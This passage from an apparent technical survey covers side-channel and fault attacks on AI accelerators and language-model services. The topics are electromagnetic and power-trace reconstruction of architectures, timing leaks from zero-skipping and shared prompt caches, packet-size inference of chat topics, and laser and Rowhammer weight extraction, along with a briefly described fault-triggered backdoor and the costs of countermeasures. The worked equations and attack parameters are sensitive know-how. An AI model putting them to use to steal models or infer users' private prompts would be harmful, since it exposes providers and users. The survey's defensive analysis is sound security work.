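ModelSpy reconstructs a model's layer structure with an average accuracy of 97.6% across the five GPUs, which Popular Science reported as a maximum. The accuracy is calculated over samples, so a long convolution counts far more than a short activation layer. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each sequence. The average was 0.14 corrections per layer, with 0.046 for variants of AlexNet and 0.20 for the much deeper ResNet-101.

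Accuracy also depends on how well the attacker's training set-up matches the victim's. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on one GPU and tested it on another of the same generation, it labelled about 86% to 92% of samples correctly. When the two GPUs were from different generations, accuracy averaged 70.5%. When they trained it on networks running in PyTorch, a common software library, and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, another library, accuracy was 66.9%, but training on both libraries brought it back up to 95.0%. An attacker who can find out what hardware and software the victim uses, or can train on many combinations, has a large advantage.

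Each inference in these tests processed between 64 and 784 inputs at once. A service that handles one image at a time would finish each layer much sooner, and short layers were the hardest for ModelSpy to identify. Xiao and colleagues also recorded signals from larger language models but reported no reconstruction accuracy for them. Such models often run on several GPUs at once, and an attacker would have to separate the GPUs' emissions.

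### Layer settings in NVDLA's power traces

The shape of a power trace can reveal a layer's settings on accelerators with more regular hardware than a GPU. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay studied NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design that NVIDIA also uses in its Jetson Xavier computers. They built its smallest version on an FPGA board and measured the chip's power supply, so their attack requires physical access.

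The settings of a convolution determine how much work it involves. If an image is n pixels wide, the kernel k, the padding (empty pixels added to each edge) p and the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) s, the output is

⌊(n + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

pixels wide, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each output pixel requires k² multiply-accumulates per input channel. For a 28 × 28 image with no padding and a stride of 1, a 3 × 3 kernel takes 26² × 9 = 6,084 multiply-accumulates. A 5 × 5 kernel takes 14,400 and a 7 × 7 kernel 23,716. NVDLA does some of this work in parallel, so its run time does not grow in exact proportion, but larger kernels clearly took longer in the traces.

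Some combinations of settings are hard to tell apart by run time alone. Gupta and colleagues could separate them because a convolution on NVDLA produces regular peaks in the signal. A larger kernel makes each peak wider, while more padding adds peaks of the same width. The height of the signal shows how many kernels are running in parallel, up to eight. A layer with 20 kernels runs as groups of eight, eight and four, so the pattern appears three times.

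Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on traces from small test networks and applied them to 100 traces from LeNet, an early digit-recognition network. The classifiers identified the convolution's kernel size and number of parallel kernels in every trace, the pooling layer's kernel size in 99% of traces, and the pooling type in 95%. The researchers found the number of layers by inspecting the traces. The results are strong for a small accelerator, but the classifiers chose among a few common settings, and the LeNet test covered only the first convolution and pooling layers.

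Researchers at NC State University describe a more general attack on Google's Edge TPU that recovered all layer settings of previously unseen models from electromagnetic traces. It builds its reference recordings as it goes instead of training a classifier in advance.

### Hardware settings of FINN accelerators

A dataflow accelerator has a separate circuit for each layer, and all the circuits work at the same time on different inputs, so the layers do not appear one after another in the trace. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, attacked such accelerators generated by FINN, a software framework that turns a neural network into an FPGA design. They assumed that the attacker already knew the network and wanted to know how FINN had implemented it in hardware.

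Lomet and colleagues recovered two hardware settings of a neural network running on an FPGA. These were the number of bits in each quantised number and the folding factor, which determines how many units in each layer work in parallel. They tested the attack on eight versions of a five-layer digit-recognition network, which combined folding factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. A sensor circuit on the same FPGA recorded changes in the supply voltage. They compressed each trace from about 129,000 samples to 40 numbers and classified it with a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.

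The attack identified the folding factor from a single trace 99.7% of the time and the number of bits 93.7% of the time. Averaging four traces raised the overall accuracy to 99.96%. Processing took 0.42 seconds for one trace and 0.79 seconds for four, not including the recording. But the attacker had only eight known possibilities to distinguish, and every layer used the same settings. Choosing the settings separately for each layer would create many more combinations.

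### Why masking leaves the schedule visible

The four traces that Lomet and colleagues averaged came from different inputs. Averaging weakened the part of the signal that depended on the data and kept the part that came from the accelerator's schedule (the order and length of its operations), which was the same each time. This also helps explain why identifying an architecture can take a single recording of about a tenth of a second, while recovering weights from a GPU took up to 20 million traces.

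Masking randomises the values in a computation but not its schedule. If a designer splits every weight into two shares and multiplies each share separately, the 3 × 3 convolution above takes 12,168 multiply-accumulates and the 5 × 5 convolution takes 28,800. Both numbers have doubled, so the larger kernel still takes about 2.4 times as much work. Gupta and colleagues likewise note that masking can protect inputs and weights, but not the number or type of layers.

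Cryptographers rarely had to worry about traces revealing the sequence of operations, because the algorithms they protected, including the number of rounds, were usually public and only the key was secret. In a neural network, the sequence itself may be secret. The usual leakage test compares average traces for fixed and random inputs, so it does not detect a schedule that is the same for both. A masked accelerator can therefore pass the test while its traces show every layer.

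Inspectors could also use this kind of leakage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, to check whether the GPU was running only the work its operator had declared. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It could fail without warning if the operator ran training while the inspector recorded the reference for permitted work.

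### From architecture to weights

An attacker who knows the architecture knows how many weights each neuron has and which earlier outputs they multiply. The layer boundaries also show which part of a trace to search for each weight. Hardware settings such as weight precision narrow the search further, because correlation power analysis has to test only 16 guesses for a 4-bit weight, compared with 64 for a 6-bit weight. The attacker can use another setting, the folding factor, to work out how many multiplications overlap and so how much interference to expect.

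Weight recovery requires a more accurate architecture than ModelSpy usually provides. If each setting independently has a 94% chance of being correct, 20 settings will all be correct only about 29% of the time. A wrong kernel size, like a wrong weight, spoils the attack on later layers, but the attacker can often notice the error because no later guess fits the traces well. If three settings are doubtful and each has two options, the attacker has only eight architectures to test.

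A complete list of layers does not reveal the order in which a GPU adds up products, because the same convolution can run as several different algorithms. An attacker who knows the architecture could find the order by compiling the network for the same GPU model and disassembling the code, as Horvath and colleagues did. The attacker would still need a probe close to the chip to measure individual weights, so ModelSpy reduces the preparation for such an attack but does not replace the close-range measurement.

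An attacker who learns the architecture but not the weights can also train a similar network and use it to design images that the victim's network will misclassify. When Xiao and colleagues tried this against a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, the transformer misclassified 59% of the altered images, compared with 24% when they used a mixture of common architectures instead.

### Shielding, constant schedules and added activity

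A metal enclosure can weaken radiation at the frequencies ModelSpy uses. An ordinary computer case is not enough, since the antenna in these experiments was outside one, and the walls made little difference. Keeping strangers several metres away helps, but a larger antenna can extend the range. In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues used a parabolic antenna from more than 10 metres away. Shielding does not protect against a sensor on the power supply or the chip itself.

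Making the schedule the same for every network would remove the source of the leak. This is a stronger requirement than constant-time programming in cryptography, which only ensures that run time does not depend on secret data. A network can take the same time for every input and still reveal its layers. To make a 3 × 3 convolution indistinguishable from a 7 × 7 one in the example above, the chip would have to perform 3.9 times as many multiply-accumulates. It would also have to hide the number of layers, for instance by adding dummy layers up to a fixed maximum.

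Researchers have proposed approximations with lower overhead. *NeurObfuscator* (2021) presents a tool that changes a network's run-time trace as much as possible without changing its results. *DNN-Alias* (2023) describes splitting and deepening layers until they all produce similar traces, within a user-set limit on added run time. In tests with 700 random networks on RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, existing attacks could not accurately recover the original architectures. These tests do not show that the method would stop an attacker who trains a new classifier on networks disguised in the same way. Gupta and colleagues noted that nobody had yet evaluated such methods in detail against power traces.

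Disguising only some layers saves time, but an attacker can infer details of those layers from their neighbours. If the layer before a disguised convolution produces a 28 × 28 image and the layer after it receives a 24 × 24 one, the kernel must be 5 × 5, assuming a stride of 1 and no padding. With one pixel of padding, it would be 7 × 7. The attacker can therefore narrow the options to a short list without learning anything from the disguised layer itself.

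A defender could try to mask the emissions with radio noise or extra computation. A busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the victim's computer reduced the share of correctly labelled samples from 97.1% to 88.4%, but at two metres the share was 96.6%. A jammer strong enough to cover the whole band from 5 to 6 GHz would also disrupt Wi-Fi. Xiao and colleagues suggest running other neural networks on the GPU alongside the victim's, which would mix their memory accesses with its own. They did not test this against ModelSpy, and they warn that it could slow inference considerably. The dummy networks would also have to vary between inferences, because an attacker could learn a fixed pattern and subtract it.

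## Timing that depends on inputs, sparsity or cached results

The layer schedules that ModelSpy reads from a GPU's emissions are the same for every input. But many accelerators and online AI services use shortcuts that save work only on some inputs, so their run time depends on the data. An attacker can sometimes measure this over the internet, without a probe or an antenna.

### How zero-skipping links run time to data

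Some accelerators omit multiplications by zero. This shortcut, known as zero-skipping, can save a lot of work because ReLU produces so many zeros.

Suppose a layer of four neurons with ReLU passes its outputs to a layer of 100 neurons, on an accelerator that performs ten multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. The first neuron below is the one from the earlier example.

| | Inputs 3 and 5 | Inputs 3 and 7 |
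|---|---|---|
| Neuron with weights 4, −2 and bias 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron with weights 1, 1 and no bias | 8 | 10 |
| Neuron with weights 2, −1 and no bias | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron with weights −1, −1 and no bias | 0 | 0 |
| Non-zero outputs | 3 | 1 |
| Multiplications in the next layer | 300 | 100 |
| Clock cycles in the next layer | 30 | 10 |

Without zero-skipping, the second layer would take 400 multiplications and 40 cycles for either input. Zero-skipping lets anyone who can time the layer learn how many of the four outputs were non-zero, but not which ones or their values.

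This reveals little about a single input, but inputs of the same class tend to produce similar numbers of zeros. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) presented the class-prediction attack on embedded neural networks mentioned earlier.

An attacker who can time individual multiplications learns more. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes recovering handwritten digits from a network that skips multiplications by zero, by separating zero pixels from non-zero ones. This works because the background of a digit image consists of zeros, so it fails on general images, where few pixels are exactly zero.

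Zeros can also reveal the structure of a layer. At the edge of an image, part of a convolution's kernel lies outside the image and contributes nothing, so the outputs there have a different number of non-zero values from those in the middle. The affected border is one pixel wide for a 3 × 3 kernel with one pixel of padding, and two pixels wide for a 5 × 5 kernel with two pixels of padding. *SparseLock* (2023) describes an attack that used this effect, together with timing, to find kernel sizes on accelerators built for networks with many zeros.

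### Inferring hidden records from response times

*FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) studies services that look up private data before they run a neural network. For example, a client might send a patient number to a medical decision service, which retrieves the patient's diagnosis or past operation from its own database, feeds it to the network and returns only a recommendation. The retrieved value affects how many neurons output zero, and therefore how long the client waits.

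The attacker times requests about people whose hidden attribute is already known and trains a classifier on those timings. The attacker then times a request about the target and uses the classifier to predict the attribute. Asher and colleagues tested this on an Intel processor's ordinary vector instructions, on AMX (a matrix unit in recent Intel server processors) and on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU. With hospital records and ten possible surgical procedures, the classifier was right 61% of the time on both Intel systems and 70% on the A100. It identified 99% of caesarean sections but only 24% of blood-vessel operations. On medical scans with 11 possible labels, its accuracy was 25%.

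Comparing the classifier's accuracy on surgical procedures with the 10% expected from random guessing exaggerates the timing leak, because the classifier also received the network's answer and the patient's non-secret attributes. The two procedures it identified best were caesarean sections and prostate operations, which an attacker who knows a patient's age and sex could often guess without timing data. But accuracy varied between chips, which suggests that timing contributed something.

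Attacking over the internet is also difficult. Response times for different attributes typically differed by 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles. On a 3 GHz processor, 30,000 cycles take 10 microseconds, and internet delays can easily vary by more than that. Asher and colleagues consider the timing differences large enough for remote attacks, since earlier ones relied on differences of only 50 to 400 cycles. A remote attacker would probably still have to repeat each request many times and average the results.

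The leak originates in the hardware's matrix multiplication stage. Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences. Other power-saving features cause similar problems. *GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) used the delays caused by power gating, which switches off idle parts of a chip, to infer whether particular data had been in a model's training set.

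Timing can also depend on the design of the neural network. Akinsanya and Brennan examined adaptive neural networks, which do less computation on inputs that are easy to classify. An accelerator whose arithmetic always takes the same time would still leak information about the input, because the number of operations varies with the input.

### Constant time in some stages only

Programmers can make a single operation constant-time with moderate effort. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes how to do this for activation functions. *Whispering MLaaS* (2023) reports that the run time of common image classifiers on Intel processors revealed the class of the input, and proposes a constant-time branching operation that reduces the leak.

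Such a repair helps only if the timing of later stages does not depend on the same data. In the example above, a constant-time ReLU would take equally long for all four neurons. But it would still output three non-zero values for one input and one for the other, so the next layer would still take 30 or 10 cycles, which reveals how many of the values are zero.

Switching off zero-skipping in the second layer would make that layer take 40 cycles every time, but if a third layer still skips zeros, the total time still depends on the input. Protecting only some layers reduces the differences in total run time but may not remove them. Asher and colleagues estimate that switching off zero-skipping everywhere would increase the energy of each AMX operation by up to 25% and double the run time.

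They propose padding the response time instead. The service finishes its calculation as usual, then holds the answer until a fixed time has passed, equal to the longest time any inference takes. On the hospital records, this added 7.24% to the response time on average. The increase was so much smaller because 80% to 90% of the values in these networks were zeros for every patient. Even the slowest inference skipped most of its multiplications, so the others needed little padding.

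Padding responses to a fixed time hides the timing of every stage from a remote client, but not from an attacker with physical access to the machine. The chip still finishes early and goes idle, which would be visible in a power trace. The fixed time also has to be long enough for every possible input. If an unusual input produces so few zeros that the computation exceeds the limit, the late response reveals this.

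### Prompt caches shared between customers

Language models give remote attackers larger timing differences to measure. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before producing the first token of an answer, a model has to process the whole prompt and calculate intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. In nearly all chat models, these depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have the same keys and values for that text. A server that has stored them from one request can reuse them for a later request that begins the same way, so the answer starts sooner.

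If all customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The leak comes from the serving software's reuse of stored results, so it can occur on any accelerator.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. To produce a cache hit, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another account. To produce a miss, they sent a new random prompt. They compared the distributions of 250 response times of each kind, using a significance threshold of one false alarm in 100 million.

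The audit detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between all customers for at least one tested model. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For their chat models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared cached prompts only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation stated. DeepSeek also cached prompts, but Gu and colleagues could not detect this from its response times.

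An attacker can use this leak to check a guess, but would struggle to read an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues considered guessing a prompt one token at a time, but could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement is also difficult because the attacker's own request puts the guess into the cache. Detection became less reliable for prompts shorter than about 1,000 tokens. The risk is greater when most of the text is predictable, as in a standard form with a few personal details.

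Gu and colleagues also concluded from the audit that OpenAI's embedding model is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Reusing the start of a prompt works only if its keys and values do not depend on later tokens, and decoder-only models meet this condition.

They informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Giving each user a separate cache stops one customer from detecting another's prompts this way. It should preserve most of the savings, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. However, users can still detect their own cache hits and so learn about the model's architecture. If each organisation has its own cache, its members can still test guesses about one another's prompts. Delaying cache hits until they take as long as misses would hide both kinds of information.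 Customers would lose the faster responses, but the provider would still save computation.

### Packet sizes and speculative decoding

A language model normally produces one token at a time. Speculative decoding speeds this up by having a smaller model or a simple lookup guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. The large model can output several tokens in one step if the first three guesses are right, but only one if the first guess is wrong, so predictable text arrives in larger groups.

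Chat services usually stream an answer as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each network packet, which grows with the number of tokens inside. Speculative decoding in the serving software makes the number of tokens vary from step to step, and streaming exposes this pattern to the network. An eavesdropper might see that the first four steps of one answer produced 1, 4, 1 and 3 tokens, and those of another 2, 1, 1 and 5.

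In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether such patterns identify a question. They recorded up to 30 answers to each of 50 medical questions, trained a classifier on the packet sizes, and tried to identify the questions from new answers. The accuracy depended on the guessing method and on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

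| Method | Source of the guesses | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Stored text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences generated earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal values | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The EAGLE results come from a server more than 1,500 miles (about 2,400 km) from the client. When Wei and colleagues used the time between packets instead of packet size, the highest accuracy was 14.4%, and it fell to 6.4% when they simulated a busy server. Packet sizes did not change with server load, so they were much more reliable.

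These results assume that the eavesdropper knows all 50 possible questions in advance. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original questions and tested it on rephrased ones, the highest accuracy was 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. An eavesdropper could therefore sometimes identify the disease a patient asked about, but would often be wrong.

A user of the service can also exploit this optimisation to extract stored text. REST only guesses text from its store, so any correctly guessed group of tokens must be in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours by repeatedly asking the model to continue phrases they had already found. Padding packets does not prevent this, because the user can read the answer. Wei and colleagues recommend using only public text for the store.

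### Recognising topics in encrypted conversations

Streaming reveals information even without speculative decoding, because tokens differ in length and the time between them varies. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used packet sizes and timing to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen topic (*Whisper Leak*, 2025). They sent 28 language models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic.

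They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, while random guessing scores about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

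McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of the conversations on the topic without any false alarms, though they warn that these projections extrapolate from their test data. Even if they had tested all 11,716 unrelated questions, a single false alarm among them would mean about 0.85 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with 0.2 correct detections, and precision would fall from 100% to about 19%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that mass surveillance would produce almost no false alarms, although it is strong evidence that topics leak.

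The researchers began informing providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to streamed responses, as Cloudflare did after an earlier attack that inferred individual token lengths. All the scores for the 28 models predate these fixes.

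### The cost of padding and batching a stream

A service can disguise its packets by padding them, sending several tokens together (batching) or inserting fake packets. The table shows the two groups' measurements. Wei and colleagues report how often the attack identified which of 50 questions was asked; random guessing would be right 2% of the time. McDonald and Bar Or report the area under the precision-recall curve, so the two groups' percentages are not directly comparable.

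| Remedy | Tested by | System | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad every packet's text to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | REST | 100% | 2% | 230 times as much data |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | Wei and colleagues | REST | 100% | 27% | Roughly 5 to 9 times as much data |
| Combine 20 steps | Wei and colleagues | REST | 100% | 52% | Text appears less often |
| Combine 20 steps | Wei and colleagues | LADE | 65% | 9.2% | Text appears less often |
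| Add text of random length | McDonald and Bar Or | GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Combine 5 tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less often |
| Insert fake packets | McDonald and Bar Or | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

The factor of 230 overstates the growth in total traffic because it counts only the text in each packet, which averages about 4.5 bytes, and leaves out headers and formatting. Padding to a fixed size hides the number of tokens in a packet but not when the packet arrives. Wei and colleagues found timing much less informative in their test, although McDonald and Bar Or scored about 80% from timing alone for some models.

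Random padding, like the noise that designers add to a power trace, makes each packet less informative, but its effect partly averages out over a long answer. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leakage probably comes from the timing and cumulative size of the packets. They judge that random padding has made their attack impractical with current techniques. But their classifiers kept improving when they collected more training data from another model, so a better-resourced attacker might still succeed.

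GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect by batching. In simulations, combining at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. On real services, however, the attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time. Providers therefore have to test batching on their own services rather than rely on a batch size that worked elsewhere.

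When a service uses speculative decoding, padding individual tokens does not hide how many tokens each packet contains. If every token takes up 16 bytes, packets with one, two and four tokens contain 16, 32 and 64 bytes, so their sizes reveal the exact number of tokens. Wei and colleagues could still identify more than half of the questions after removing differences in token length. To hide the number of tokens, the service has to pad the whole packet after speculative decoding has determined how many it contains.

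Sending the complete answer at once would hide the pattern of individual steps, but users would have to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it. The total response time would still reveal roughly how many tokens the model produced. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which response time was enough to infer the target language of a translation.

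## Faults used to read weights

The attacks described so far only observe the chip. An attacker who can also induce errors can learn about the weights from how those errors affect the results. In differential fault analysis, the attacker compares a correct output with a faulty one and calculates which secret value would explain the difference. In a safe-error attack, the attacker notes only whether the output changed. Cryptographers have used both methods against secret keys for more than two decades.

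### Solving for the weights of the last layer

*SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on networks made by transfer learning, in which the attacker compares correct and faulty outputs. In transfer learning, a developer takes a public network, replaces its last layer and trains only the new one. Only the last layer's weights are then secret, so an attacker can run the public layers to compute its inputs.

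The last layer has one neuron per class and ends with softmax, which turns the neurons' sums y₁, y₂, … into probabilities:

p₁ = exp(y₁) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + …).

The attacker first runs the network normally and notes p, the probability of one class. In a second run with the same input, the attacker flips the sign of one product x · w in that class's neuron, which lowers its sum by 2xw, and notes the new probability p′. The weight is then

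w = (1 / 2x) · ln[(1/p′ − 1) / (1/p − 1)].

This works because 1/p − 1 equals the sum of the other classes' exponentials divided by exp(y) for this class. The sum does not change, so it cancels, and the fraction in the square brackets equals exp(2xw).

Suppose there are two classes, and the first class's neuron has inputs 3 and 5, weights 0.4 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.1. Its sum is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.3. The second neuron's sum is 0, so softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.5744. When the attacker flips the first product from 1.2 to −1.2, the first neuron's sum becomes −2.1 and the probability falls to 0.1091. The two terms in the fraction are then 8.166 and 0.741. Their ratio is 11.02, and its natural logarithm is 2.4. Dividing this logarithm by 2 × 3 gives 0.4, the correct weight. To find the bias, the attacker flips its sign and uses the same equation with x = 1.

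An attacker needs one fault to read each weight or bias. ResNet-50, an image classifier, passes 2,048 values to its last layer, so reading a new last layer with ten classes takes 20,480 faults for the weights and ten for the biases.

The equation works only for a layer whose inputs the attacker knows and whose sums go straight into the visible probabilities. If the last two layers are secret, neither meets both conditions. The attacker cannot calculate the last layer's inputs, and an error in the layer before it must pass through an activation function and unknown weights to reach the output. CPA, by contrast, starts at the first layer and works forwards.

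Flipping a sign also requires a number format with a separate sign bit, such as floating point. In the 8-bit integers that most embedded networks use, flipping the highest bit turns 4 into −124 and 5 into −123. Both weights fall by 128, so the change in the output reveals only that the weight was not negative.

Breier and colleagues recovered the last layers of 11 well-known networks with errors of at most 10⁻¹³, but they flipped the bits in software, using 64-bit numbers. Their only physical measurement was an electromagnetic trace of a microcontroller that showed each of a neuron's 20 multiplications. An attacker could use such a trace to time the fault.

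### Testing stored bits one at a time

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, targeted all the layers of networks with 8-bit weights. Microcontrollers usually keep the weights in flash memory. A laser pulse fired as the processor reads a weight can force one chosen bit to 1, and a bit that is already 1 stays the same. The pulse affects only the value being read, and *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* confirms that the stored data does not change.

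The table shows what happens to the earlier example neuron, with weights 4 and −2 and a bias of 1, when the attacker forces bits of the first weight (00000100 in binary) to 1.

| Bit forced to 1 | Weight used | Output for inputs 3 and 5 | Output for inputs 3 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Second-lowest | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Third-lowest | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If forcing a weight bit to 1 changes the output, the bit was 0. If the output stays the same, the bit may have been 1, or it may have been 0 and the error had no visible effect. For example, with inputs 3 and 9, forcing the lowest bit to 1 raises the sum from −5 to −2, but ReLU outputs 0 in both cases.

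The number of bits revealed therefore depends heavily on the choice of inputs. The networks in this study return a whole-number score from 0 to 127 for each class. When one class scores 127 and the rest score 0, small errors rarely change the scores. On a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ten classes, an input with such a certain answer revealed 1,656 bits on average, compared with 55,388 for an input with a less certain one. Hector and colleagues generated inputs that produce less certain answers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters random images and keeps those whose scores come closest to a chosen target.

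The attacker can also infer many of the 1 bits. In the table, forcing the lowest bit changes the output for inputs 3 and 5. Forcing the third-lowest bit would have a larger effect if that bit were 0, so it is probably 1. With 5,000 inputs, this rule raised the share of recovered bits in the convolutional network from 47% to 80%, and fewer than 1% of the inferred bits were wrong. For the highest bits, which determine the sign, 150 inputs were enough to recover 80%, and 1,500 were enough to recover 90%.

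Those results come from simulations. Hector and colleagues also tried the attack with a real laser on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller whose package they had opened. In about three hours, they recovered 90% of the highest bits of the weights in a much smaller network with 15 inputs. For this first experiment, they already knew the weights, and the chip signalled when to fire the laser.

Reading the weights of larger networks takes much longer, because each run tests one bit with one input. Testing only the highest bit of each of the convolutional network's 89,440 weights with 150 inputs takes 13.4 million runs, or 23 days at the laser test's 150 milliseconds per run. Each run of a larger network would take longer on the same chip, although the researchers had switched off compiler optimisations that would shorten it.

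### Reading bits from neighbouring memory rows

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) tested the DeepSteal attack on a desktop computer. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim, and the program uses Rowhammer to cause errors in its own memory. The attack requires neither a laser nor access to the network's output.

Some memory cells are weak enough to flip under Rowhammer, but they flip reliably only if the cells directly above and below hold the opposite value. Suppose a weak cell in the attacker's memory holds 0. The attacker stores a 1 on one side of it, arranges for a bit of the victim's weights to lie on the other side, and repeatedly activates both outer rows. If the weak cell flips, the victim's bit is 1; otherwise it is 0. The weights do not change, so the network keeps giving correct answers.

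Only 0.017% of the cells in the tested memory were weak, so the attack has to make the operating system move the weights many times to place different bits beside weak cells. Rakin and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. After about 4,000 rounds, they had recovered 90% of the weights' highest bits. This took 10.4 days when they concentrated on those bits. Collecting every bit they could reach took 17.3 days and recovered all eight bits of 55% to 63% of the weights, depending on the layer.

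### What incomplete weights are worth

Knowing a few bits of a weight narrows it to a range. For example, if the first two bits of an 8-bit weight are both 0, the weight lies between 0 and 63. Rakin and colleagues train a substitute network that starts with such weights in the middle of their ranges. They penalize large moves away from the middle and, until a final fine-tuning phase, push any weight that leaves its range back towards it. They train on 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the original training set.

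The table gives results for ResNet-18. Agreement is the share of test images that the substitute and the victim assign to the same class. The last column gives the victim's accuracy on images that the attacker has altered to mislead the substitute, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Stolen information | Days | Substitute's accuracy | Agreement | Victim's accuracy on altered images |
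|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | – | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| Highest bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 77.0% | 78.2% | 54.8% |
| Highest bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 85.4% | 87.0% | 12.5% |
| Highest bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% |
| All available bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 | 89.2% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Everything | – | 93.2% | 100% | 0% |

The highest bits of the weights are the most useful to an attacker. Recovering 90% of them, or about 11% of all the bits, closed 78% of the accuracy gap between the architecture alone and the complete model. The other bits added half a percentage point of accuracy. After 1,500 rounds, when the attack had recovered at least half of the highest bits in most layers, accuracy had risen by only about four percentage points.

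The value of a leak also depends on how well an attacker can do without it. On German traffic signs, a substitute model trained without stolen bits already reached 98.7% accuracy, so stolen bits could add little. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, stolen bits raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.8% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the victim model.

Hector and colleagues trained their substitutes in the same way, also with 8% of the training data. With 90% of the highest bits and whatever other bits the attack had recovered, the convolutional substitute reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with the victim's 79.4%, and agreed with the victim on 85.6% of images. With 60% of the highest bits, its accuracy was 40.6%. They did not compare the substitutes with a network trained on the same images without stolen bits, so their results are weaker evidence than DeepSteal's of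 how much the bits contributed.

### Errors on real devices in 2025 and 2026

Several early fault attacks on neural networks were only simulated, as *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) noted. Researchers have since induced errors in many real devices, but rarely to read weights. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier experiments, of which 15 aimed to make the network misclassify inputs and two extracted weights. Those two are the laser attack by Hector and colleagues and a 2026 attack by Mun and colleagues, who used electromagnetic pulses to recover weights and biases of output layers on an 8-bit microcontroller. Mun and colleagues thus attacked, on a real chip, the kind of target that SNIFF had attacked in simulation.

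An electromagnetic pulse is cheaper than a laser and does not require opening the package, but it can be much less precise. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired pulses at a memory chip holding the weights of four image classifiers. With floating-point weights, a single injection destroyed almost all accuracy, because corrupted exponents produced values that are not valid numbers. With 8-bit integer weights, the largest network, VGG-11, kept an accuracy of around 70%. Such errors are useful for sabotage, but an output full of invalid numbers would reveal almost nothing about the weights. Reading weights requires an error in one known bit or product.

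Hommes and colleagues produced more precise errors in July 2026, using electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers. They first studied how each fault changed the data, then planted a backdoor in the network that is triggered by one particular value in a feature map, the array of numbers that a convolutional layer produces. When a fault creates that value, the network assigns the attacker's chosen class in 95% to 100% of cases. Without the fault, it behaves normally. The attack doesn't read any weights, and the attacker has to tamper with the model before the victim installs it. But it shows that fairly inexpensive equipment can change a chosen intermediate value repeatably, which is one requirement for extracting weights without a laser.

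### Duplicated computation and output checks

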